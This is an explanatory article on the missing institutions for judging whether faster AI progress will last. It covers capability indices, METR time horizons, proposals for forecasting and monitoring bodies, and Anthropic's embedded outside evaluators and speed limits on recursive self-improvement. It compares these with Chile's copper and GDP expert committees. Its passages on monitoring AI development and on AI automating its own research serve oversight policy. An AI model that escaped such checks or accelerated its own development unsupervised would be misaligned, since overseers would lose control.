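# Independent bodies for judging whether gains in AI capability will last

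## What it means for a gain in AI capability to last

An independent body for judging whether gains in artificial intelligence (AI) capability will last would be a standing group of experts. It would examine sudden improvements in AI and publish opinions on whether the faster progress will continue. It would also estimate the long-run trends in what AI systems can do and in the computing power they use. No organisation appears to have exactly this job, though several research groups do parts of the work and economics has bodies with a similar task.

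Claims that AI progress is speeding up have become common. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported a similar finding from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Both findings cover only a year or two and don't establish what the pace will be afterwards.

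A capability gain is an increase in what AI systems can do, as shown by tests or observed use. The gain is durable if it, or the faster pace of progress it is part of, continues after the conditions that produced it have ended. It is transient if it disappears under better measurement, or if progress soon returns to its earlier pace.

### How researchers measure capability

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models to compare them. A benchmark is saturated when models score near the top and it no longer separates a good model from a better one. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the usual remedy, which is to write a harder test. After models had saturated MMLU, a broad exam, its lead author helped write Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at first scored 13.4%. Saturation can also make progress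 look faster than it is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that several benchmarks may saturate in quick succession without any acceleration in progress, because raw scores do not show how hard the tests are relative to one another.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get round this. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, estimating each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on several of them. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as one from 140 to 150. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, for its own models.

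Saying that AI capability is growing "twice as fast" means that it gains twice as many points a year, which assumes that every point is worth the same amount. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure meets this condition. Each degree of temperature is the same amount of "hotter", but every measure of AI capability tracks something related to capability, and equal steps on the measure may not be equal steps in capability. An index can still be useful, but a claimed doubling of pace is always relative to a particular scale.

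METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Under the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks under timed conditions, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For each AI model it then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

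1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the model may finish in minutes. It does not cover everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) gave error bars of roughly a factor of two in each direction. It also reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

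Other measures describe how a model was made. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A standard estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Qwen2-72B, a Chinese model with 72 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats it as a reduction, through better software, in the compute a developer needs to reach the same level of capability.

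Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text held back from that training, so lower is better. It does not measure what later stages of training add.

### Whether a gain is real and whether the pace will continue

When an AI index jumps, better tests can show whether the systems really became that much more capable. Whether they will keep improving at the new speed depends on what caused the jump and whether that cause will persist.

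When a gain in capability is real, the main uncertainty is usually the pace of future progress, because an ability once achieved is seldom lost. The developer keeps the trained model, and competitors tend to work out the method. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, calculates what would remain if the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 were an aberration. Time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in those years instead of every seven, which makes nearly seven doublings in 24 months instead of about three and a half. Models would therefore still end up with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have given them, a gain equal to two extra years of progress at the old pace.

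A sudden rise in an index admits four readings.

An apparent gain may be a measurement error. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, an extra term that had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction shortened the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. An error that inflates the newest results most makes progress look faster than it is. Developers can produce a similar distortion by prioritizing high scores on well-known tests over the abilities those tests should measure, which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* calls "benchmaxxing".

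A level shift is a one-time step up, after which progress continues at the old pace. A new technique could lift every later model by the same amount without speeding up the discovery of the next technique. A step up can also come with faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) studied the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and found both a one-time jump and progress two to three times as fast as before.

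A temporary speed-up raises the pace of progress but depends on something that cannot continue. Growth in computing power is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole by taking a growing share of the supply. Once the leading companies hold most of it, their compute growth must slow towards the growth rate of chip production, unless production accelerates. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tie growth in the time horizon to growth in compute, though their model assumes that software progress cannot sustain itself.

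The remaining meaning is a lasting trend break, a date after which AI progresses at a different rate and does not return to the earlier one. The cause researchers discuss most is AI R&D acceleration, the use of AI to speed up AI research and development. If better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models, the new pace could continue after a spending boom ends, though other limits may still slow it.

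### A worked example

Suppose an index stands at 100 and has normally risen 15 points a year, which is the baseline trend. This is close to the pace of the best ECI scores between April 2024 and the end of 2025. In the latest year, the index rises 30 points instead. The table shows the index's level after that year and after three years, assuming a temporary speed-up lasts one year.

| Reading | Index after 1 year | Gap to old trend | Index after 3 years | Gap to old trend |
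|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error, once corrected | 115 | 0 | 145 | 0 |
| Level shift | 130 | 15 | 160 | 15 |
| One-year speed-up | 130 | 15 | 160 | 15 |
| Lasting doubling of pace | 130 | 15 | 190 | 45 |

After one year, a level shift, a one-year speed-up and a lasting doubling all leave the index at 130, so even an exact measurement of that number alone cannot tell them apart. Under a lasting doubling, the gap above the earlier trend reaches 30 points after two years and 45 after three, while under the other two it stays at 15. A verdict after one year is therefore a real-time estimate, one based on the data available at the time, and later data may revise it.

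When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that ratio held, a model 15 points above the old trend could complete tasks 8 times as long as the trend implied, and a model 45 points above it could complete tasks about 500 times as long.

The level shift and the one-year speed-up have the same yearly figures, but they have different causes and different implications for later progress. A speed-up driven by spending can last a second year if the spending continues, which would leave the index 30 points above the old trend. It can also use up progress that would have come later. If the index rose 30 points in the first year and none in the second, it would be back on the old trend after two years, even though no model had lost any ability.

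When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, it was unclear whether the gain in capability would last. The model looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's scale. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after lagging behind. Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. Models might have learned general skills that would carry over to ever longer tasks, or AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the fluke and the large increase in compute were the most plausible explanations, but that it was too early to rule any out.

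By November, a single step at Mythos no longer fitted the data. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the public models alone were still consistent with such a step and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR had also seen scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and with those included, the pace since October 2025 was about 1.9 times the earlier one. However, one year of data cannot distinguish a long temporary speed-up from a permanent one.

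*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes most of the improvement of the preceding two years to reasoning, and projects a plateau in the near future unless there is another breakthrough of the same size. But the paper's model assumes this plateau, which the data don't require, and METR's later figures are evidence against it.

### Who would use a verdict, and what mistakes cost

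A verdict can mistake a temporary burst for a permanent change, or the reverse. In the worked example, the two mistakes are the same size, though their consequences may differ. If a planner expects a lasting doubling but gets a one-year speed-up, the forecast for the end of year three is 30 points too high, and the reverse mistake makes it 30 points too low.

Governments write rules that depend on the pace of AI progress. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses thresholds of training compute, and Epoch AI notes that any such threshold must either rise over time or cover a large number of models as compute grows. A government that mistakes a temporary burst for a lasting change may impose burdens the technology never warrants, while one that dismisses a lasting change may find its safeguards out of date before they take effect. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the general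 problem the "evidence dilemma". As the law firm Wiggin summarizes it, policymakers must either act quickly on limited evidence, and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait and intervene too late. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the costs of adjustment plausibly rise with the speed of change, and that sudden increases in capability leave less time to put technical and social protections in place. A needless rule can do real harm, but repealing it is easier than recovering lost preparation time.

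For AI companies, the pace of progress determines how soon a model may need stronger security or closer testing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company invited METR in partly because the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks grow. A company that wrongly assumes a lasting acceleration may delay useful products or buy more computing capacity than it can use. A company can also underestimate an acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 to have understated the acceleration then under way.

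Central banks care about AI capability indirectly, through its effect on productivity (output per hour of work), where they face the same ambiguity. Sytsma (2025) warns in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* that a temporary surge of investment can raise output per hour and give a misleading signal about the long run. *Productivity and Employment*, a Money and Banking commentary on the US Federal Reserve's new task force on the subject, describes two possible mistakes. If AI has permanently raised productivity growth and the bank does not see it, the bank will underestimate what the economy can produce and raise interest rates to slow a healthy expansion. If the bank mistakes a temporary boom for a new trend, it will keep rates too low for too long, which leads to inflation. The commentary cites the economist Athanasios Orphanides, who attributed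 the inflation of the 1970s chiefly to the second kind of mistake. Policymakers did not notice that growth in the economy's capacity had slowed, and they stimulated an economy that had no slack.

Even with a correct verdict on whether a gain in AI capability will last, a central bank would still have to judge what the gain will do to the economy. Money and Banking reports a survey in which Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast growth in 2030 under several scenarios for AI. Disagreement about what a given level of capability would do to the economy accounted for roughly 16 percent of the variance in their forecasts, about 50 times as much as disagreement about how capable AI would become.

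## The proposals, and the organisations that already do part of the work

No one appears to have proposed a standing body to judge whether faster AI progress will last, such as an AI counterpart to the committee of economists that dates American recessions. But since 2023, think tanks and researchers have proposed several institutions with related tasks. In 2026, leaders of AI companies also began to call for controls on the pace of AI development, and such controls would need an agreed measure of that pace.

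### Proposals for forecasting and monitoring bodies

In April 2026, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a detailed case for independent forecasting, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They judged these methods immature. Too few forecasts have come due for anyone to know which forecasters are accurate. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and test questions have leaked into training data. Outsiders also cannot continuously track what the newest models can do.

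Sarma and colleagues want influential models of AI progress to face the kind of scrutiny that economists apply to macroeconomic projections. Reviewers would attack the main assumptions, show how far the results move when an input changes, and compare earlier predictions with what happened. The RAND researchers also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An AI company has an obvious stake in such forecasts, since its ability to raise money and the rules it faces may both depend on how fast people think its models are improving. (By the researchers' own account, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, which they then checked and revised. It is a curious way to produce an argument for independence from AI companies.)

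The proposals would spread the work of checking forecasts across universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships, so that it could survive the loss of any one of them. Government and philanthropic funders would pay for continuous testing outside the AI companies. A network like this is harder to capture or close than a single office. But if five institutions publish five estimates of the trend, none of them has to say which estimate a government should use.

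The RAND researchers also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. In 2024 and 2025, time horizons, meaning the length of task that the best models could complete, doubled about every 3.5 months. At that pace, they would grow about elevenfold between annual reports. Sarma and colleagues would instead follow several indicators in real time, such as time horizons, scores on privately held tests, and AI researchers' own accounts of how much the technology helps them. The system should be able to detect a break in the trend as well as project it forward.

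Detecting a break quickly is a different task from judging whether it will last, and a monitor that reacts to each new data point will also raise more false alarms. The events that RAND would use to trigger a review of government plans include AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both concern a level of capability or automation, so a planner who saw either happen would likewise know that the old assumptions were wrong, but not how fast progress would be from then on.

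*A center applying epistemic best practices to predicting & evaluating AI progress*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to a single institution. It says that not all the organisations doing this work combine technical expertise, forecasting skill and institutional legitimacy. The centre would publish plain answers on how capable a given system is, criticise weak academic evaluations, and host adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. It could also offer forecasting services and training to AI groups. It would have no power to demand a company's data, so its influence would come from its reputation. If it earned income from AI companies, it would be judging some of its own customers.

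In Britain, the think tank Policy Exchange has proposed an institution with an official role. de Minckwitz (2025), in *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, argued that the structure of the British state does not suit the speed of technological change. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the plan includes an Office for Superintelligence that would operate like the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, though their tasks would differ. The fiscal watchdog mainly produces a forecast, which the government adopts as its official one unless it explains to Parliament why it disagrees. The new office would give expert guidance to public bodies and audit how well the government had prepared for the technology. It would need some view of where AI was heading to do this, but could presumably take that view from someone else.

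The Carnegie Council (2023), an American ethics institute, published a proposal for a Global AI Observatory. The observatory would gather data, much of it scattered or secret at the time, on how much is spent on AI, where the spending takes place and what people use the technology for. Ideally it would also set rules for access to AI models. Its investment figures would help show whether a burst of progress depended on spending that could not continue. Its own forecasts, though, would come from working groups and cover AI's effects on areas such as labour markets and healthcare.

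The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank on international affairs, recommended two separate processes to deal with the conflict between scientific rigour and political acceptance. The United Nations would lead a broad review of AI over several years, and governments would take part so that they would accept its conclusions. Independent scientists would lead an annual assessment of the risks of advanced AI. The paper warned that a purely technical process inside the UN might weaken the content on risk and still lack the political legitimacy that UN involvement should bring. The International AI Safety Report already does much of what Carnegie wanted from the annual assessment. A body that judges the pace of AI would face the same choice, because governments are more likely to accept a verdict they have negotiated, but they may also soften it or delay it until the pace has changed again.

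### Calls to control the pace of AI development

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools for setting the pace at which AI automates its own development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but argued that society may need the option of taking more time, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

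The statement contains no measure of progress, no threshold and no plan for an institution. The signatories admit that they find it hard to predict how much automated research will speed up AI. They have access to the internal evidence, which suggests that the companies do not already have a figure that outsiders lack. Some signatories also disagreed about how to proceed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, commented that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the US government became involved.

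In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more specific, three-step proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, evaluators from outside organisations would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others, and called on governments to require it of its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

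Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help to assess whether its models and training methods are producing systems that behave as intended. Estimating the pace of progress was not on this list, but Anthropic added something close to it a few days later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures and promised that the outside evaluators would monitor figures of this kind:

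- how much AI research and development AI itself performs
- how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own
- how the company divides its computing power among different uses

The figures on automated research and on computing power are the useful ones for judging whether a gain will last. A rising share of research done by AI would be some evidence that the gain has a cause that could sustain itself, though the share alone does not show how much faster the research goes. Figures on computing power could show that a company had moved resources into training for a few months and would soon have no more to move. They may also be easier to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

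In October Anthropic announced that METR had begun this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and described a pledge by companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The arrangements differ a good deal. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

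| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, currently METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its hardware, and can see roughly what its risk assessment teams see. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted content. The six employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the internal design of the models.

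The restriction on architecture could matter more for a verdict on pace than for a safety review. Suppose a company's models improve sharply after a design change. Evaluators who can examine the change might recognise an improvement that the company can make only once. If they see only the test scores and the computing budget, they would have to leave open whether the company had found a faster way to keep improving. More generally, thezvi argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies had not delivered the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

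### What a verdict on pace could decide

OpenAI and Anthropic have since discussed rules that would give such a verdict practical force. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised loss as a research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

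OpenAI's data show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A body that tracked only loss would have reported that progress had almost stopped, while other measures showed it speeding up. Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens in different ways, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Somebody would have to convert the figures to a common basis before using them to set a common limit.

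*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and provide for pacing the frontier of AI. Setting a speed limit means deciding how to measure speed and over what period. If a company exceeded the limit for three months after a large delivery of chips, for example, a regulator would need to know whether to expect a fourth month above it. A judgement about durability could inform such decisions, but the proposals so far concentrate on safety and do not create a separate body to make that judgement.

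### The existing organisations

Several organisations already produce parts of the evidence. The table compares the ones whose work comes closest.

| Organisation | Mandate | Access | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Published research and its members' expertise | Annual report, with a preliminary one in July 2026 |
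| OECD | Help governments understand and compare AI capabilities | Published evidence and expert judgement | Capability indicators and scenarios to 2030 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Study serious risks from advanced AI for the UK government | Models, some before release, by agreement with companies | Test results and research on safeguards |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test AI systems and develop standards, especially for national security | Models, by voluntary agreement with companies | Evaluations and technical guidance |
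| METR | Evaluate advanced models and their risks | Public models, and internal data at Anthropic | Time horizons, capability updates and risk assessments |
| Epoch AI | Collect data on AI and study its trends | Mainly public data and its own tests | The ECI, estimates of compute and dated changes of pace |

The UN panel has the broadest political backing. Countries agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly set its terms in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research without recommending policies. During the negotiations, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a council of states, a committee of experts and a working group on AI capabilities. Such a working group could track the pace of progress. But a panel that summarises published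 research once a year can draw only on what companies and researchers have already released, so its conclusions will lag behind the newest models.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, claims the role of neutral judge most directly. It describes itself as an independent and authoritative body that can fill the gap in knowledge about AI capabilities, and presents its indicators as a way for policymakers to check technology leaders' claims about progress. The indicators describe what AI can do at a given time. The OECD has also prepared scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030, and it considers all four plausible, which is a reasonable summary of expert uncertainty. A finance ministry could use the scenarios to test its plans, but it would still need someone to tell it which scenario was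 becoming more likely as evidence arrived.

Sarma and colleagues count the British and American government institutes among the organisations that already perform aspects of independent capability evaluation. Companies let both institutes test models that outsiders may not yet have seen, but this access depends on agreements, which makes it less secure than a legal power to demand data. The British institute has also reported on trends across its tests. Both institutes concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their tests are a selective sample of AI progress. A sudden improvement in cyber skills may be urgent news for a security agency even if the pace of general progress has not changed.

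The UK government has set up a separate organisation to study how AI affects productivity and other parts of the economy. Its prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), describes a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the technology ministry. The institute's researchers will need assumptions about future capability, but its purpose is to find out how capability turns into economic effects. It would therefore be a likely user of an official estimate of the AI trend.

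METR has come closest to investigating the question from the inside. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), its staff left another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to form it because they wanted credible outside evaluations to help the public and policymakers understand the pace of progress. It continues to test public models. In a recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, though AI companies give it access to their models.

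METR's study of the pace of development at Anthropic was separate from its work as an embedded evaluator and began well before it. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks. It could publish its main conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The study shows that a company can let outsiders investigate a change of pace in some depth, but it does not oblige Anthropic to allow another study next year or other companies to allow one at all.

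Epoch AI covers many companies, mostly from the outside. Of the six organisations, it most resembles a recession-dating committee, because it estimates when the trend changed and by how much. Its own index shows the pace of progress nearly doubling in April 2024, and it also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI regards the two findings as consistent, and both show that progress sped up that year. But a planner would want to know whether the pace rose by 40% or nearly doubled, and no organisation is responsible for settling that question.

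### The task that nobody has

None of these organisations has a mandate to state regularly whether a change in the pace of AI progress is likely to last, and to revise that statement as later data arrive. METR and Epoch AI could choose to do this, and some of their work comes close. But no government or law requires them to, and both can turn to other subjects when their funding or interests change.

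No organisation combines deep access with broad coverage, and judging progress at the frontier requires both. Suppose the leading company's models score 100 on an index and gain 15 points a year, while a rival's score 85 and speed up from 15 points a year to 30. After one year, both have reached 115. Evaluators inside the rival would correctly report that its pace had doubled, even though the best score in the world had risen by the usual 15 points. An observer with public data on both companies would see the rival catching up, but might not know whether the cause was better methods or a one-time increase in computing power. The observer therefore could not say whether the rival would keep gaining 30 points a year and overtake the leader.

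Filling this gap would require comparable data from every major developer. Sarma and colleagues think companies can track how far AI is automating their own research much more reliably than outsiders who infer it from indirect signs. But a company that is alone in sharing these figures may help its competitors or invite regulation, so Sarma and colleagues suggest common standards and coordinated sharing. Mulani and Whittlestone's earlier paper, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested a pilot scheme in which leading AI companies would share information with a government office so that it could anticipate new risks and opportunities. Companies could use the same scheme to send figures on compute and automated research to a body that estimates the trend.

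Better data would not guarantee agreement. The RAND researchers observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon AGI will arrive. They would like forecasters to explain whether their disagreements are about facts, theories or values, which they consider more useful than a consensus. A standing body could follow that advice and publish its members' disagreements, but it would still need a procedure for deciding when the evidence was strong enough to announce a change in the trend, and a rule for what to do when its members could not agree.

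## What similar bodies in economics have achieved

Economists have worked on separating lasting changes from temporary ones for much longer than AI researchers have, and some countries assign part of this work to standing committees. Chile's arrangement comes closest to what a body for AI would do. Copper is the country's main export and an important source of government revenue, and its price swings widely. Since 2001 Chile has followed a fiscal rule, a formula that limits government spending based on the long-run price of copper and the trend in gross domestic product (GDP). Committees of outside experts supply the estimates behind both. When the price of copper rises, they judge how much of the increase will last, and their answer changes the next year's budget.

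### How Chile's committees reach a number

Dipres, the budget office of the finance ministry, runs both committees. Economists and copper specialists apply to join public registers, and the ministry chooses each year's members from them. The country's fiscal council, an independent watchdog, proposes names for vacant seats. Nobody may serve for more than six years in a row. According to one Dipres record, members of the copper committee take part in a personal capacity, so their estimates do not commit their employers. In 2019, according to Dipres, the experts also signed a sworn declaration that they were eligible.

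The process takes weeks. Dipres' *Calendario Proceso de Consulta 2025* (2025) set 14 July for choosing the members and 21 July for their first meeting. The experts had until 14 August to send in their projections, and the ministry planned to publish the results on 29 August, in time for the 2026 budget.

Dipres reported that in 2024 each copper expert projected a price for every year from 2025 to 2034, which gives an average for the decade. Schmidt-Hebbel (2012), in *Fiscal Policy for Commodity Exporting Countries*, explains that each GDP expert originally forecast the growth of capital, the labour force and productivity. The ministry used these forecasts in a model of the economy to calculate trend GDP, the output Chile would produce without booms and slumps.

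The ministry discards the members' highest and lowest figures and averages the rest. The result is binding for the budget. Members do not vote or negotiate a joint opinion, so such a committee cannot deadlock. It also never has to explain a common view, and until 2022 members did not have to give reasons for their individual views.

The estimates then enter the spending formula, which Fuentes, Schmidt-Hebbel and Soto (2020), in *Fiscal Rule and Public Investment in Chile*, write as

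G = R* − B*.

G is government spending and B* is the target for the budget balance, which each government sets for itself. R* is adjusted revenue, the amount the state would collect if GDP were on its trend and copper sold at its long-run price. For taxes outside mining, a simple form of the adjustment is

T* = T × (Y* / Y)^ε,

where T is the tax actually collected, Y is GDP, Y* is trend GDP, and ε measures how strongly tax revenue responds to GDP. For copper, a simplified version is

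C* = C − q × (P − P*),

where C is the state's copper revenue, P is the market price, P* is the experts' long-run price, and q is the extra revenue the state receives for each extra dollar on the price.

Suppose copper sells for $5.00 a pound and five experts forecast long-run prices of $3.20, $3.80, $4.00, $4.20 and $6.00. The average without the highest and lowest forecasts is $4.00. Suppose also that GDP is 1,000, trend GDP is 2% higher, and the state collects 200 in ordinary taxes and 50 from copper. With ε at 1.05, the value the ministry used until 2008, adjusted tax revenue is 204.2. If each dollar on the copper price is worth 10 to the state, the $1.00 gap between the market price and the average forecast reduces copper revenue to an adjusted 40. Total adjusted revenue is 244.2. Chile's first target was a surplus of 1% of GDP, which is 10 in this example, so the government may spend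 234.2. It collects 250 and saves 15.8.

If the experts had judged that the $5.00 price would last, the government could have spent 10 more, or 1% of GDP, on the same income that year. The $6.00 forecast has no effect in this example because the ministry discards it. A plain average of all five forecasts would have given $4.24. Discarding extremes does not protect against an error the whole committee shares. If all five forecasts were 50 cents too high, the official price would be too.

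### How well the estimates held up

Chile's experts did share errors. Fuentes and colleagues compared the projections used in each budget with later estimates for the same years. Between 2003 and 2019, projected trend growth was too high by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. The projections also overstated the output gap, which in Chile's budgets means the shortfall of actual GDP from its trend. They put the economy below its trend in every year from 2001 to 2019, by an average of 2.15%, while later estimates put the average at 0.05%. An economy that appears to be below its trend for 19 years in a row probably has a lower trend than its forecasters believe.

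An overestimate of that size would let the government in the example above overspend by about 0.44% of GDP every year. After ten years, this overspending would have added more than 4% of GDP to the public debt, before interest.

Fuentes and colleagues suggest that the forecasters missed a slowdown that had begun in the late 1990s, gave past data too much weight and relied on a single model of growth. The experts were not solely to blame, since the ministry turned the growth rates they supplied into a trend and a gap. But the budgets projected a slump every year, and either the experts or the ministry could have noticed this in the published record.

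The copper committee made a different mistake by letting its forecasts follow recent prices. They were too low during the boom of 2004 to 2013, when the state saved more than the rule intended, and too high after the boom ended. Schmidt-Hebbel found correlations of 0.63 to 0.77 between the two committees' projections and current or recent values of growth and the copper price. Some correlation is reasonable because today's price carries information about future prices. But if a committee raises its ten-year forecast whenever the price rises, the forecast partly reflects the boom it was meant to exclude.

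Chile's fiscal rule steadied public spending. Since 2001, government revenue growth has varied almost four times as much as spending growth. Fuentes and colleagues conclude that the rule worked flawlessly during the copper boom, when it shielded the budget from demands to spend the windfall. But by Schmidt-Hebbel's figures, government spending grew by an average of 10% a year from 2006 to 2009 while GDP grew by 2.7%, largely because the committee kept raising its estimate of the long-run copper price and the government lowered its savings target.

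Governments also moved their targets when they were about to miss them. *Avances metodológicos e institucionales de la regla fiscal en Chile 2022-2025* (Acevedo Olavarría, Valdivieso Sastre and colleagues, 2025), a history of the rule by budget office officials, reports that the government met its target in 14 of 21 years. Governments met the targets they had originally announced in nine of those years. Public debt rose from 4% of GDP in 2007 to 40% in 2023, though the financial crisis, the pandemic and deliberate deficits contributed more to this than the committees' errors did.

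### The loss of credibility and the fiscal councils

The worst damage to the rule's reputation came from changes to the formula. When the financial crisis reached Chile, the government kept its independent forecasters but changed how it used their forecasts. The finance ministry widened the list of things for which it adjusted revenue. In January 2009, for example, it began to treat temporary tax cuts as part of the cycle, so the revenue they cost no longer counted against the target. Libertad y Desarrollo's *Corbo Commission's Report* (2011), a commentary by a Chilean think tank, gives an adjusted deficit of 1.2% of GDP for 2009 under the method then in force. Under a later expert committee's method, it was 2.9%.

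In May 2010 a new government appointed that committee, under Vittorio Corbo, a former governor of the central bank, to repair the rule. The committee wanted the ministry to announce changes of method before using them and to publish enough detail for outsiders to check its calculations. It also recommended a permanent fiscal council and escape clauses, which would let a government openly suspend the rule in an emergency instead of redefining it. The ministry reversed the disputed adjustments in 2010, but the escape clause did not come until 2024.

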